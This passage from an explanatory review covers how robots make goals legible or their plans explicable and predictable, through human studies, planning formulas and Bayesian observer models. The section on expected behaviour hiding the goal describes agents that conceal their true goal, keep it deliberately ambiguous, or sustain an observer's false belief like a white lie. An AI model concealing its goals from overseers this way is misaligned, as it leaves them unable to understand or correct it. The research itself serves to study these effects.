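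Confidence, with wrong answers counted against it, was highest at 40. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison with 320, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. People who saw the most extreme version were also much more likely to believe that neither object was the dot's goal.

The main experiment could not have detected this, because anyone who stopped the video had to choose one of the two objects. Someone who thought the dot had gone wrong, but that the right-hand object was the more likely goal, would have been counted as correct. The legibility formula also assumes that the goal is one of the two objects. At a table, a person who thinks the arm is reaching for neither cup may well keep their hands out of the way, even if they would have guessed the correct cup if made to choose.

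### Making tea with a robot

Little depends on whether someone watching a video guesses the robot's goal correctly. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. Nobody told the participants which cup was next, so they had to watch the arm to find out.

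Each round consisted of four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two back cups, so participants had to infer the first and third cups but could work out the second and fourth by elimination. The third order was the main test of legibility because the back cups were close together, while the front cups were far apart.

Every participant did one round with each of three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and functional. All three motions took the same time. Functional motion just reaches the cup without hitting anything. A planner generated several functional paths by random search, and Dragan and colleagues deliberately picked the least legible one. The functional condition is therefore close to a worst case, so the comparison between legible and predictable motion is more informative.

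People identified the third cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well. Legible motion doesn't help someone who already knows the goal. One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round and needed hardly any time even with functional motion.

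Inferring the goal earlier did not clearly save time overall. Fifteen people finished the order sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Video recordings showed that some people who had started on the right ingredients looked back at the robot to make sure, and so lost some of the time they had gained.

Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion. When they had to say which version was easiest, which they were fastest with and which they preferred, it did significantly better than predictable motion. It also tended to score higher on the rating scales for fluency, trust and other qualities, but not significantly, and the two were rated the same for safety and comfort. Functional motion did worse on every scale, and several people saw a purpose in its erratic path. One thought the robot was searching before it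 chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked me".

Participants also rated how well each motion matched what they would have expected. They tended to rate the legible motion higher than the predictable one, even though predictable motion is by definition the motion people expect. Their ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. Some called the direct reach inefficient or said that it had started towards the other cup, which was not true. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. People seem to have decided that the motion they found easiest to work with was also the one they would have expected.

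They checked this with 16 people online, who thought about how the robot would reach and then watched both motions without having to coordinate with it. These people chose the predictable motion about 70 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but the two results together are a reason to be careful with questionnaires, because someone who has just worked with a robot and says it behaved as expected may partly mean that it was easy to work with.

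The tea robot always fetched a cup that belonged to the order, but a person who supervises a robot also needs to notice when it is heading for the wrong place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people stand beside a real arm as it put coloured shapes into holes. They could push the arm onto a different course at any time. Half of them had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75 per cent of its 64 attempts if left alone, and the other half had one that would have succeeded in 25 per cent. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it set off towards holes it was not going to use.

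With both legible and predictable motion, people were more sensitive to errors by the competent robot than by the incompetent one. They more often failed to make a necessary correction when the robot was incompetent, and more often made an unnecessary one when it was competent. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. Perhaps people with the incompetent robot tired of correcting it. Each combination of competence and motion had only ten participants, so the detailed results may not replicate. Still, it seems that legible motion can give a supervisor an early chance to step in, and that the robot's record affects whether they take it.

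### Straight paths and pointing hands

A crowded scene is a harder test for exaggeration than a choice between two objects. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues used a row of 15 cups, ten of which were targets. Thirty people sat in front of a real two-armed Baxter robot, and each watched 150 eight-second reaches. They kept a physical pointer aimed at the cup they thought the arm was going for, and the experimenters recorded when the pointer settled on the right one.

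People answered fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. They were second fastest when the hand pointed but followed an exaggerated curve. Zhao and colleagues conclude that curves which help with two targets can confuse people when there are many, but the difference between these two paths was not significant in any of their tests. Their results support only the weaker claim that the curve gave no benefit. This fits the legibility formula, which favours a direct reach when the target has neighbours on both sides, as nearly every cup in a long row does.

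The direction the hand pointed had a clearer effect. In another version, the hand followed the same straight line but pointed down at the table, and people took significantly longer to find the cup. The curved path may have come second because of the way its hand pointed.

The path that required the least change in the arm's joint angles did worst, particularly early in the movement. It often took the hand past the cup and back. People improved with practice more on this path than on the others, but it never became as clear as the straight reach with a pointing hand.

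In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) began by filming 14 people reaching for one of two bottles, both casually and while trying to show an observer which bottle they wanted, in either order. When trying to communicate, people took longer (750 milliseconds on average instead of 650) and opened their hand to its widest earlier in the movement. They often changed their grip too, for example by taking the further bottle from the top. They rarely exaggerated the path of their reach, and did so mainly when one bottle was partly in the way of the other.

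Thirty other people then watched videos of a simulated arm that used these cues in every combination. They stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 with no cues. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.629, while all four cues together lowered it to 0.444, the best result. A longer movement combined with a change of grip scored almost as well (0.460) without exaggeration.

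The benefit of longer movements may be partly an artefact, because a viewer's reaction time is a smaller fraction of a longer video. The harm from exaggeration is harder to dismiss, though Kebüde and colleagues point out that the videos had a single viewpoint with poor depth. Kebüde and colleagues copied the arm's path from one of the people they had filmed, and Zhao and colleagues designed their curves by hand, so neither experiment used the legibility formula to decide how far the arm should swing in that scene. The results are therefore evidence against exaggerating as a general habit, but weaker evidence against paths that an optimiser has fitted to the scene.

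The robot's body matters too. Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several published methods and found that the best one depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested the legibility formulas. They generated trajectories without using any of the formulas, asked people how legible these were, and compared their answers with each formula's predictions. Most formulas predicted the answers moderately well, but none captured everything that affected people's judgements. The viewing angle changed how legible a trajectory was, and only one formula took it into account.

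### Walking past a robot

Goyal and colleagues studied people who were also moving. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a mock hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a slow wheeled robot came the other way. They met five versions of the robot. One made its destination legible, one signalled a passing side that the experimenters had chosen at random, two adapted the side to the person's movement, and one was not designed to be legible.

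The table shows people's ratings of each version's competence, on a scale from 1 to 9. It also shows how many seconds before their closest encounter the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot signalled | Competence | Seconds on a clear course | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted (method called Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
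| Passing side, adapted (method using artificial targets) | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

Making the destination legible was no better than signalling nothing. People already knew that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, and they complained that it ignored where they were. A fixed passing side gave people a clear course much earlier but did not make the robot seem more competent, perhaps because the robot ignored which way they were going.

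Keeping to the usual side does not fully explain the gains. In 69 per cent of all encounters, person and robot passed on the same side, which suggests a shared convention. The robot that chose its side at random often broke this convention but still did much better than the robot that signalled nothing.

It is less certain that people inferred the robot's intention sooner. A robot that moves aside early puts itself and the person on a clear course even if the person hasn't noticed, and the versions that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues added the measure of clear courses afterwards, in an exploratory analysis. People's answers about whether they could quickly and accurately tell the robot's goal did not differ significantly between versions.

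In a second experiment, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the two adaptive versions and the one that signalled nothing. The distraction slowed their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 metres a second, and they reported about twice as much mental demand as the first group. Even so, they were on a clear course 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest encounter with the adaptive versions, compared with 0.81 seconds with the version that signalled nothing. They also changed speed less abruptly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside that version.

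But the distracted walkers' ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly. They apparently benefited from the robot's movement without forming an opinion about it, so a survey alone would have missed the benefit. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legibility would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres a second, which left people plenty of time to react, so a faster robot would be a harder test.

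### When motion is the wrong channel

A robot can also signal its next action with lights, text or sound. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals with body movement on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short clips in which the robot was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or meet one at a crossing. They chose its next action from six options, including "Other". Within each situation, the robot's path stayed the same and only the signal changed.

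With no signal, people were right 14 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing. Body movement, such as a lean towards a turn or a bow to give way, raised this to 44 per cent. Lights raised it to 58 per cent, a spoken phrase to 82 per cent and text on a display to 88 per cent. Adding a second matching signal to lights, speech or text did not make people more accurate.

The setup of the comparison favoured text and speech. They named the next action, the display was large and easy to see in the videos, and no traffic drowned out the voice. Cohen and colleagues had not optimised the body movements for legibility, and the path stayed the same, so the robot couldn't reveal its destination by taking a detour. The results don't show how a well-planned legible path would compare with a sign. They do suggest that postures are a poor substitute for words when an observer has to distinguish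 several kinds of action. The direction of a path can indicate where a robot is going, but not whether it is stopping for good or waiting for someone to cross.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw no signal were wrong about six times in seven, yet rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. With text or speech, confidence rose above 5.5. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the signals. Confidence dropped more when body movement contradicted another signal than when two of the other signals contradicted each other, though not below the level with no signal. Designers who add a voice to a robot still need to check what its movement may suggest to people.

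Motion is also a poor way to signal a goal when the observer can't see it properly. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, note that legible movements are wasted if the robot makes them outside the observer's field of view. They designed a method that places these movements where a particular person can see them, and tested it online with 300 people who watched first-person videos of robot waiters. If the person's back is turned, no path will help, and a sound is the obvious alternative.

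At a crowded table, telling people "the blue one" is probably clearer than any curved motion. But text and speech have drawbacks too. Cohen and colleagues mention noise, visual clutter, awkward viewing positions and people who don't share a language.

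## When is behaviour expected, and can expected behaviour hide the goal?

People expect behaviour when it is close to something their model of the agent would produce. This behaviour can still hide the goal, because several goals may call for the same actions, and because an agent can do what people expect for reasons they don't know.

Most work on this comes from automated planning. Expectations are harder to write down for whole tasks than for single movements. For a reach across a table, a roboticist can at least start by assuming that people expect short paths. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) points out that there is no such widely accepted model of what people expect for tasks in general.

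### Closeness to an expected plan

Explicability measures how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a goal that the observer already knows. The observer's model yields a set of expected plans, usually the cheapest ones the observer believes the agent could follow. In the definition that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give, only the nearest of these plans counts:

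distance from expectation = the smallest D(π, π′) over all expected plans π′

Here π is the agent's plan, and D measures how much two plans differ, such as by their difference in cost or the number of actions they don't share. The smaller D is, the more explicable the plan. If a person would be equally unsurprised to see a robot lay the plates first or the cups first, both orders are fully explicable.

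The agent can't always adopt the plan the observer expects, because that plan may be very inefficient or impossible for the agent. Planners therefore usually search for a plan that is both efficient and close to what the observer expects.

Plan predictability concerns the part of the plan that the observer hasn't seen yet. The simplest score counts the ways of finishing the plan that are still open, in the observer's model, after the agent's first steps:

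plan predictability = 1 / number of ways of finishing

If only one way of finishing is left, the score is 1. If four are left, it is 0.25.

These terms are easy to confuse. In robotics, "predictable motion" is motion that matches what the observer expects for a known goal. This is closer to explicability than to plan predictability, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as explicability for motion. But the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues lists the robotics work under plan predictability. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) note in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* that the two ideas coincide before the agent has done anything, because the whole plan is then still to come.

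| Property | Does the observer know the goal? | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | No | The behaviour so far points to the true goal |
| Predictable motion | Yes | The whole motion is close to the one the observer expects |
| Explicability | Yes | The whole plan is close to one the observer expects |
| Plan predictability | Yes | Few ways of finishing remain after the first steps |

### Three small grids

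Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with three drawings of an agent that moves from cell to cell on a grid and can't go backwards. In one drawing, the agent has three possible goals. On a legible path, the agent commits to one of them with its first action, while on another path all three remain likely in the early stages.

Another drawing shows the robot whose protruding arm might hit the wall. The observer expects the straight route, so that route is explicable and the safer detour is not. But once the robot has taken the first step of the detour, it can finish in only one way. Its plan is then predictable but still inexplicable, because the observer knows exactly where the robot will go next but not why it is going that way.

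The remaining drawing shows plans that are all explicable but differ in predictability. The same thing happens when the goal is one column to the right of the agent and two rows up. The three shortest routes are right-up-up, up-right-up and up-up-right, and an observer who expects a shortest route will find any of them explicable. If the agent first moves right, only one shortest route is left and plan predictability is 1. If it first moves up, two are left and plan predictability is 0.5. Someone standing in the middle of the grid would then have to wait for another step to know whether they were in the way.

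### When an odd start makes the rest clear

Observers revise their judgement as they see more of an agent's behaviour. An opening that looked inexplicable can become explicable a few actions later, or the other way round. Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons for this. The observer may not have thought of the plan the agent is following, or the agent's actions may change what the observer believes about the agent.

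Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, describe a rover that has to put something in a storage area and observe two marked places. The rover picks up a resource close to the storage area, so an observer expects it to store the resource next. Instead it drives off in another direction, which surprises the observer but makes sense, because one of the marked places lies that way. Then the rover drives straight back, and the observer can find no purpose in the move.

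Whether an action makes sense to an observer can depend on its order in the plan. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a self-driving car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The signal would have made sense to passengers before the turn. If explicability is the share of actions that make sense to the observer, that last action lowers it from 1 to two-thirds. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) defines explicability by comparing the robot's plan with expectations that the observer updates as the robot acts.

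Fisac and colleagues have a robot make an odd first move so that a person can predict the rest of its route. For example, a robot must visit five targets, and the person watching knows this. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, the person can be fairly sure that it will go to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order.

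Simply counting the ways of finishing would miss this, because 24 orders are possible after any first visit. Fisac and colleagues therefore weight each ending by its cost, using the same exponential rule as inverse planning:

P(ending | first t actions, goal) = exp(−β × cost of that ending) / the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible endings

They call this probability the plan's t-predictability. Their planner searches for the plan with the highest t-predictability, so it chooses the beginning and the end together. Unlike a robot that reaches legibly, which has a fixed goal to convey, this robot can also change what it has to convey by picking an ending that is easy to foresee.

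In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit none, one or two of the targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they thought the robot would follow. One robot took the shortest route, another planned for an observer who had seen it visit one target, and a third planned for an observer who had seen it visit two. People predicted the order best when the robot had planned for the number of visits they had seen, though after two visits the robots that planned for one and for two did about equally well. The formula's probabilities correlated with people's success at 0.87. Fisac and colleagues had chosen layouts where the formula predicted large gains, so the advantage would probably be smaller in an ordinary room.

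People didn't always like the robot they could predict best. Among those who saw two targets, some found the robot that planned for two easy to predict, while others complained about its "weird starting points" or called it misleading. Those who had seen fewer than two targets saw the odd start but didn't get its benefit, and one suspected the robot was trying to trick them. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a robot should balance how easy its plan is to predict at each stage, since a person may look up at any moment.

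They then ran a smaller study with real robots and 14 people. The main robot switched off five power sources on the floor, and the participant had to steer a toy robot to the third, fourth and fifth before the main robot got there. People succeeded more often when the main robot planned for an observer who had seen one target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. Some of the layouts had favoured the shortest route online, which makes the result more convincing. People seem willing to accept one slightly inefficient step when it helps them with their own part of the job.

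### Learning what people expect

Fisac and colleagues could assume that people expect short routes. When researchers can't make such an assumption, they have to collect people's judgements and train a program to predict them.

Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by working out what each action is for. They ask people to label each action with the task it seems to serve, such as "collect", "store" or "observe" for a rover. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that people can label. People can also label the task they expect next, and Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" in yet another sense, to mean the share of these forecasts that are correct. A statistical model learns from examples how people label actions and then labels new plans, so a planner can search for plans that people would find easy to label. In simulated rover problems, plans chosen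 for correct forecasts were at most 12 per cent longer, on average, than an ordinary planner's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones. The robot's least-effort plan could therefore include extra moves with light blocks that seemed pointless to anyone watching. The training set had 23 problems, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of an explicable plan and a least-effort plan for each of eight new towers. They connected 97.3 per cent of the actions in the explicable plans to the task, compared with 77.8 per cent in the least-effort plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92.

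The only label available was "building tower", so in practice people were deciding whether each move helped build the tower. This is a reasonable test of whether a step looks wasted, but it tells us less about tasks where an action could serve several purposes.

Kulkarni and colleagues ask people for a simpler judgement, which is whether each action in a plan is explicable or not. The plan's score is the share of actions that people accept. The researchers also build a version of the observer's model and use it to generate expected plans. They then measure how far the robot's plan is from the nearest expected one in three respects:

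- which actions the two plans have in common
- which actions make later actions possible
- which states the plans pass through

A regression learns to predict people's scores from these distances. No single distance would be enough. For example, if a car signals too late when changing lanes, its plan contains the same actions as the expected plan, so the distance on the first measure is zero.

A test of this approach used a simulated self-driving car and training data from 20 licensed drivers. Ten people then scored plans for 13 new problems, and they rated the explicable plan above the most efficient plan in every one. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of the problems.

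In another test, a real robot delivered drinks and electronic devices around an office. Its most efficient plan was to carry a cup and a device on the same tray, while the explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people scored the separate trips higher, and they gave the lowest scores to some plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices.

### Expectation or preference?

These people may have been reporting what they would like rather than what they expected. Chakraborti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on both studies, concede that the experiments are open to this objection.

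The car study shows the problem. To build the observer's model, Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 drivers eight questions, all about what the car "should" do. All 20 agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. But anyone who drives has seen cars change lanes without signalling, and someone who wants a car to signal may not be confident that it will. In the delivery study, an expert wrote the observer's model and penalised putting a cup and a device on the same tray. People may have rated that plan lower because they could picture coffee spilling on a laptop, even if it was the plan they would expect from a delivery robot.

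Chakraborti and colleagues think the distinction may make no difference to the planning algorithm, and it can be hard to draw. If a robot vacuums while its owner is asleep, the owner may object because they dislike the noise or because they never thought anyone would design a robot to do that. The robot should stop in either case.

The distinction matters if the aim is to help people anticipate the robot, because expectations and preferences can change separately. After a month of watching the delivery robot carry coffee beside laptops, office workers would expect it to do so, but they would probably still want it to stop. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. A program trained on preferences would not pick up this change in expectations.

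The labels Zhang and colleagues collected have a different weakness. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. When we see a neighbour climb in through a window, we may guess that they have lost their keys, but we probably wouldn't have expected them to climb in.

The simplest remedy is to ask people to predict what the robot will do before they see what it does, as Fisac and colleagues did with the targets. This prevents much of the hindsight and avoids the problem in the tea-making study, where people seemed to decide afterwards that they had expected whatever was easiest to work with.

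People also differ. The drivers split almost evenly on two of the eight questions, including whether a car should signal when it merely swerves from the centre of its lane. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the observer's model. A model learned from a crowd may therefore fit a typical rater better than it fits the person beside the robot.

A robot could instead ask a language model how people would see its behaviour. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with GPT-4 on 20 short descriptions of robot behaviour. The questions included whether an observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible or predictable. A hundred people answered the same questions and mostly got them right, and GPT-4's answers were similar to theirs.

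The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 got almost all 20 cases wrong. In a video version with the robot blurred out, 15 of 20 people correctly chose "can't say". Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 and may not fail this way, but a similar check would be sensible for any model used in place of an observer.

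### One observer who may be wrong

Legibility assumes an observer who is considering several goals, while explicability and plan predictability assume one who already knows the goal. A real person watching a robot may be unsure of its goal, its abilities and its next step all at once. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, therefore derive all three measures from a single model of the observer.

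This observer has a list of possible models of the agent, which may differ in the goal, the abilities or the costs they assign to it. The list also includes a special entry, M₀, for the possibility that the agent fits none of the models the observer knows. The robot may have broken down, for example, or it may have a task that nobody mentioned. Under M₀ every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the agent were acting at random. M₀ starts with a low probability, and the observer updates the whole list by Bayes' rule as the agent acts. The measures are then proportional to these probabilities:

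explicability: the probability of all the known models together, or 1 − P(M₀ | behaviour so far)

legibility: the probability of the known models that contain the agent's true goal

plan predictability: the probability that the agent will finish in the way it is planning to

On this account, an action is explicable if the observer can attribute it to a model they already have in mind. If there is only one such model, the new definition agrees with the older one based on distance. The probability of a complete plan under that model falls exponentially as its cost rises above that of the best plan, so higher-cost plans are less explicable.

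M₀ makes the most difference when the agent does something very strange. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that can move down, left or right and never revisits a cell. The office manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or the mail. The robot takes a roundabout path from which it can still reach the coffee but not the mail. This path is highly legible by the usual definition, since coffee is the only goal left, but the manager would more likely wonder what had gone wrong.

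An example with made-up numbers shows how M₀ captures this. Suppose the manager initially gives coffee and the mail a probability of 49.5 per cent each and M₀ 1 per cent. A robot fetching coffee would take this path one time in a million, a robot fetching the mail never, and a robot acting at random one time in a hundred. Without M₀, the manager would be certain the goal was coffee. When M₀ is included, multiplying each initial probability by the probability of the path gives 0.495 × 0.000001 for coffee and 0.01 × 0.01 for M₀, so the probability of coffee falls to about half of one per cent.

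Adding M₀ to the list would also help with the robot arm and the two cups. In the legibility formula for motion, the cost of the movement so far cancels out. With M₀ included, it no longer cancels, because a random agent is as likely to take a high-cost path as a low-cost one. A wild detour then makes both cups less probable. M₀ therefore supplies the missing description of how a robot with an unknown purpose moves, but "at random" is a crude description. The movements of a robot that was tidying up, for example, would also fit neither cup, but they would hardly be random.

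Legibility can therefore never exceed explicability, because the models that contain the true goal are only some of the known models. If an agent's behaviour is too strange to fit any known model, it can't reveal the agent's goal.

### Do people reason this way?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this consequence on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw the robot take either a direct path towards the coffee or a roundabout one that ruled out the mail. Participants read in the instructions that the robot might have other tasks, and the map also showed a plant and a bin. Of the 31 people who saw the direct path and passed a check on the rules, 28 said the robot was going for the coffee. Of the 30 who saw the roundabout path, 27 said it was going for neither the coffee nor the mail.

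This large difference fits the earlier result that people who watched a wildly exaggerated path often thought the dot was heading for neither object. But the instructions and the clutter suggested that the robot might be doing something else. Without them, more people might have guessed coffee. The result therefore applies best to places like a real office, where a robot could plausibly have many tasks.

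The Bayesian account also predicts that if two detours are equally far from the expected path, the one that passes up more good alternatives will be less explicable. In another test, 22 people rated the same detour on two maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the detour scored 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and only just significant (p = 0.04). The analysis also left out 12 people who had not described a straight line as the path they expected.

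The account is less convincing on plan predictability. The paper's formula weights each model's forecast by how probable the model was before the agent moved, whereas Bayes' rule would use its probability afterwards. The difference matters when the opening is odd. If the opening persuades observers that the robot is broken, they should expect anything, so the rest of the plan becomes harder to predict unless the surroundings leave only one route. People in Fisac and colleagues' experiment did predict the rest after an odd start, but they knew the task, saw each robot many times, and could answer only by choosing an order in which the robot would finish the task.

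Later work has kept the single observer. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on a framework by Miura and Zilberstein in which the agent's success depends on what the observer comes to believe about it. Legibility, explicability and predictability are then different objectives for the same kind of planner.

### How expected behaviour can hide the goal

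In the Bayesian account, behaviour is explicable if one or more of the known models can explain it. If the office robot set off along a path that suits both the coffee and the mail, observers wouldn't be surprised, but they couldn't tell which it was fetching.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared how surprised people were by such an ambiguous path and by one that could lead only to the coffee. On average, the 32 people who saw the ambiguous path rated their surprise at 2.2 out of 7, and the 31 who saw the unambiguous path rated theirs at 1.9. The difference was not statistically significant, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. People clearly found neither path very surprising, so a lack of surprise is poor evidence that someone knows the robot's goal.

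An observer may also feel sure of the goal and be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent can pursue a different goal and achieve the expected one along the way. A robot that carries the mail past every desk to map the office looks just like one that delivers the mail by a thorough route. Its behaviour would be explicable and, after a while, easy to predict, but the observer would not learn that it was making a map.

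Explicable planning can create false beliefs of this kind even when nobody intends it. It is most useful when the observer's model of the agent is wrong and the agent can't correct it by explaining. The agent then acts as the wrong model predicts, which gives the observer more reason to believe that model. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They suggest a milder version in which the agent considers only plans that are best by its own standards and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. The observer may still end up with a false belief, but the agent hasn't followed a worse plan to maintain it.

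For privacy, an agent can also deliberately keep its goal ambiguous by maximising the number of goals its behaviour leaves open, which a legible agent minimises. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) puts both in one planner, where a legible plan is consistent with at most a chosen number of goals and an ambiguous plan with at least a chosen number. When the observer assigns probabilities to the goals, ambiguity is greatest if every goal looks equally likely. Plan predictability can be reversed too, with the agent leaving open as many ways as possible of reaching a goal the observer already knows. All of these calculations need a model of the observer, and a better model helps the agent either reveal its goal or conceal it.

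## How do planners choose actions that reveal a goal?

Planners reveal a goal by choosing actions that would make little sense if the agent had a different goal. For example, *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* describes a robot that can assemble either a chair or a table. Both need legs, but only a chair needs a seat and a back. The robot can therefore show that it is making a chair by starting with the seat, whereas starting with the legs would leave both goals possible.

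This is the same idea as legible motion, but a plan consists of separate actions, such as picking up a seat. An optimiser can't adjust these gradually, as it does the path of an arm, so a planner has to compare different sequences of actions. As in explicable planning, it is also unclear which costs people have in mind. And the observer may not know the same facts as the robot. If the seats are in a locked cupboard and only the robot knows this, someone who sees it start with the legs may conclude that it is making a table.

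Much of this work uses classical planning, which describes the world as a list of facts that are either true or false. Each action has a cost, some facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and some facts that it makes true or false. A plan must lead from the initial state to a state where all the goal's facts are true, and planners usually look for a plan with a low total cost.

### Signalling before working

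In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) treat informing the observer as the task itself. They point out that a person supervising a team of robots would be overwhelmed if every robot announced its intentions aloud. Their planner simulates an observer who assigns each candidate goal a probability and updates it after every action. The planner looks for actions that make this observer nearly certain of the true goal as early as possible. It stops when the true goal's probability exceeds every rival's by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidate goals. With two goals, the true one needs a probability of at least 0.75.

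Actions that reveal a goal don't have to bring the robot closer to it. In one example, a robot wants to spell BASH with lettered blocks, but an observer knows only that the word will be BASH or HABS. The efficient first move is to put the H on the table, but this suits both words. Instead, the robot picks up the S and builds ASH on top of the B, where it can't complete the word, and then has to take the A off again. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an adult who keeps bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that they want to put something inside. Once the observer understands the goal, the robot can switch to an ordinary planner to achieve it.

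The tests covered nine kinds of problem and compared the transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that simply pursues the goal. All the observers were simulated. Two types of observer judged how well the robot's actions fitted an efficient plan for each goal. With these observers, the transparent planner needed on average 37 to 85 per cent as many actions as LAMA to make its goal clear.

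The third type of observer counted landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. To reveal its goal to this observer, the transparent planner needed about as many actions as LAMA in five kinds of problem and between 34 and 92 per cent more in the other four. It had planned for an observer who reasons about costs, and its detours made it reach the landmarks later. A robot that is wrong about how people reason may therefore reveal its goal sooner by pursuing it directly.

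The comparison stopped as soon as the observer had understood the goal, so it leaves out any work the robot would have to do afterwards, such as taking ASH apart.

### Ruling out the other goals

A Unified Framework defines legibility by counting goals instead of assigning probabilities to them. Its observer knows the candidate goals, the initial state and what each action does, but sees only signals from sensors. For example, a sensor on a robot's gripper might show that the robot has lifted a block from the table, but not which block. The observer keeps a list of all the states that fit the signals so far. A plan is j-legible if the states left on the list at the end satisfy at most j of the candidate goals.

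This guarantee applies only to the end of the plan, because the observer receives all the signals after the agent has finished. Suppose the sensor shows what kind of part the robot is holding. A robot that makes a chair will eventually pick up a seat and a back, so its plan is 1-legible even if it starts with the legs. The definition is therefore more useful to someone who reads a log afterwards than to someone who works beside the robot.

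The observer's partial view also makes planning much harder because the planner has to track sets of possible states. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The *Unified Framework* algorithm first searches with one possible state from the observer's list, then with two, and so on until it finds a plan.

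### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Both of these methods need a specially built planner. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, instead use existing software, in a method they first presented at a workshop in 2021. It works on problems written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems:

1. A planner generates up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal.
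2. The program translates each plan into the observer's view of it, for example by removing actions the observer would miss.
3. After each step of a plan, it estimates how probable the observer would consider each candidate goal.
4. It averages the resulting legibility scores over the whole plan, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest total.

The third step also uses an ordinary planner. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan and the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far. The program then compares their costs:

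R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

R is 1 if the observed actions fit a lowest-cost plan for the goal. If making a table normally has a cost of 8, but picking up a seat and putting it back raises the cost to 10, R for the table is 8/10, or 0.8. The probability of each goal is proportional to exp(R/τ) multiplied by its prior probability. A smaller τ represents an observer who is less tolerant of detours.

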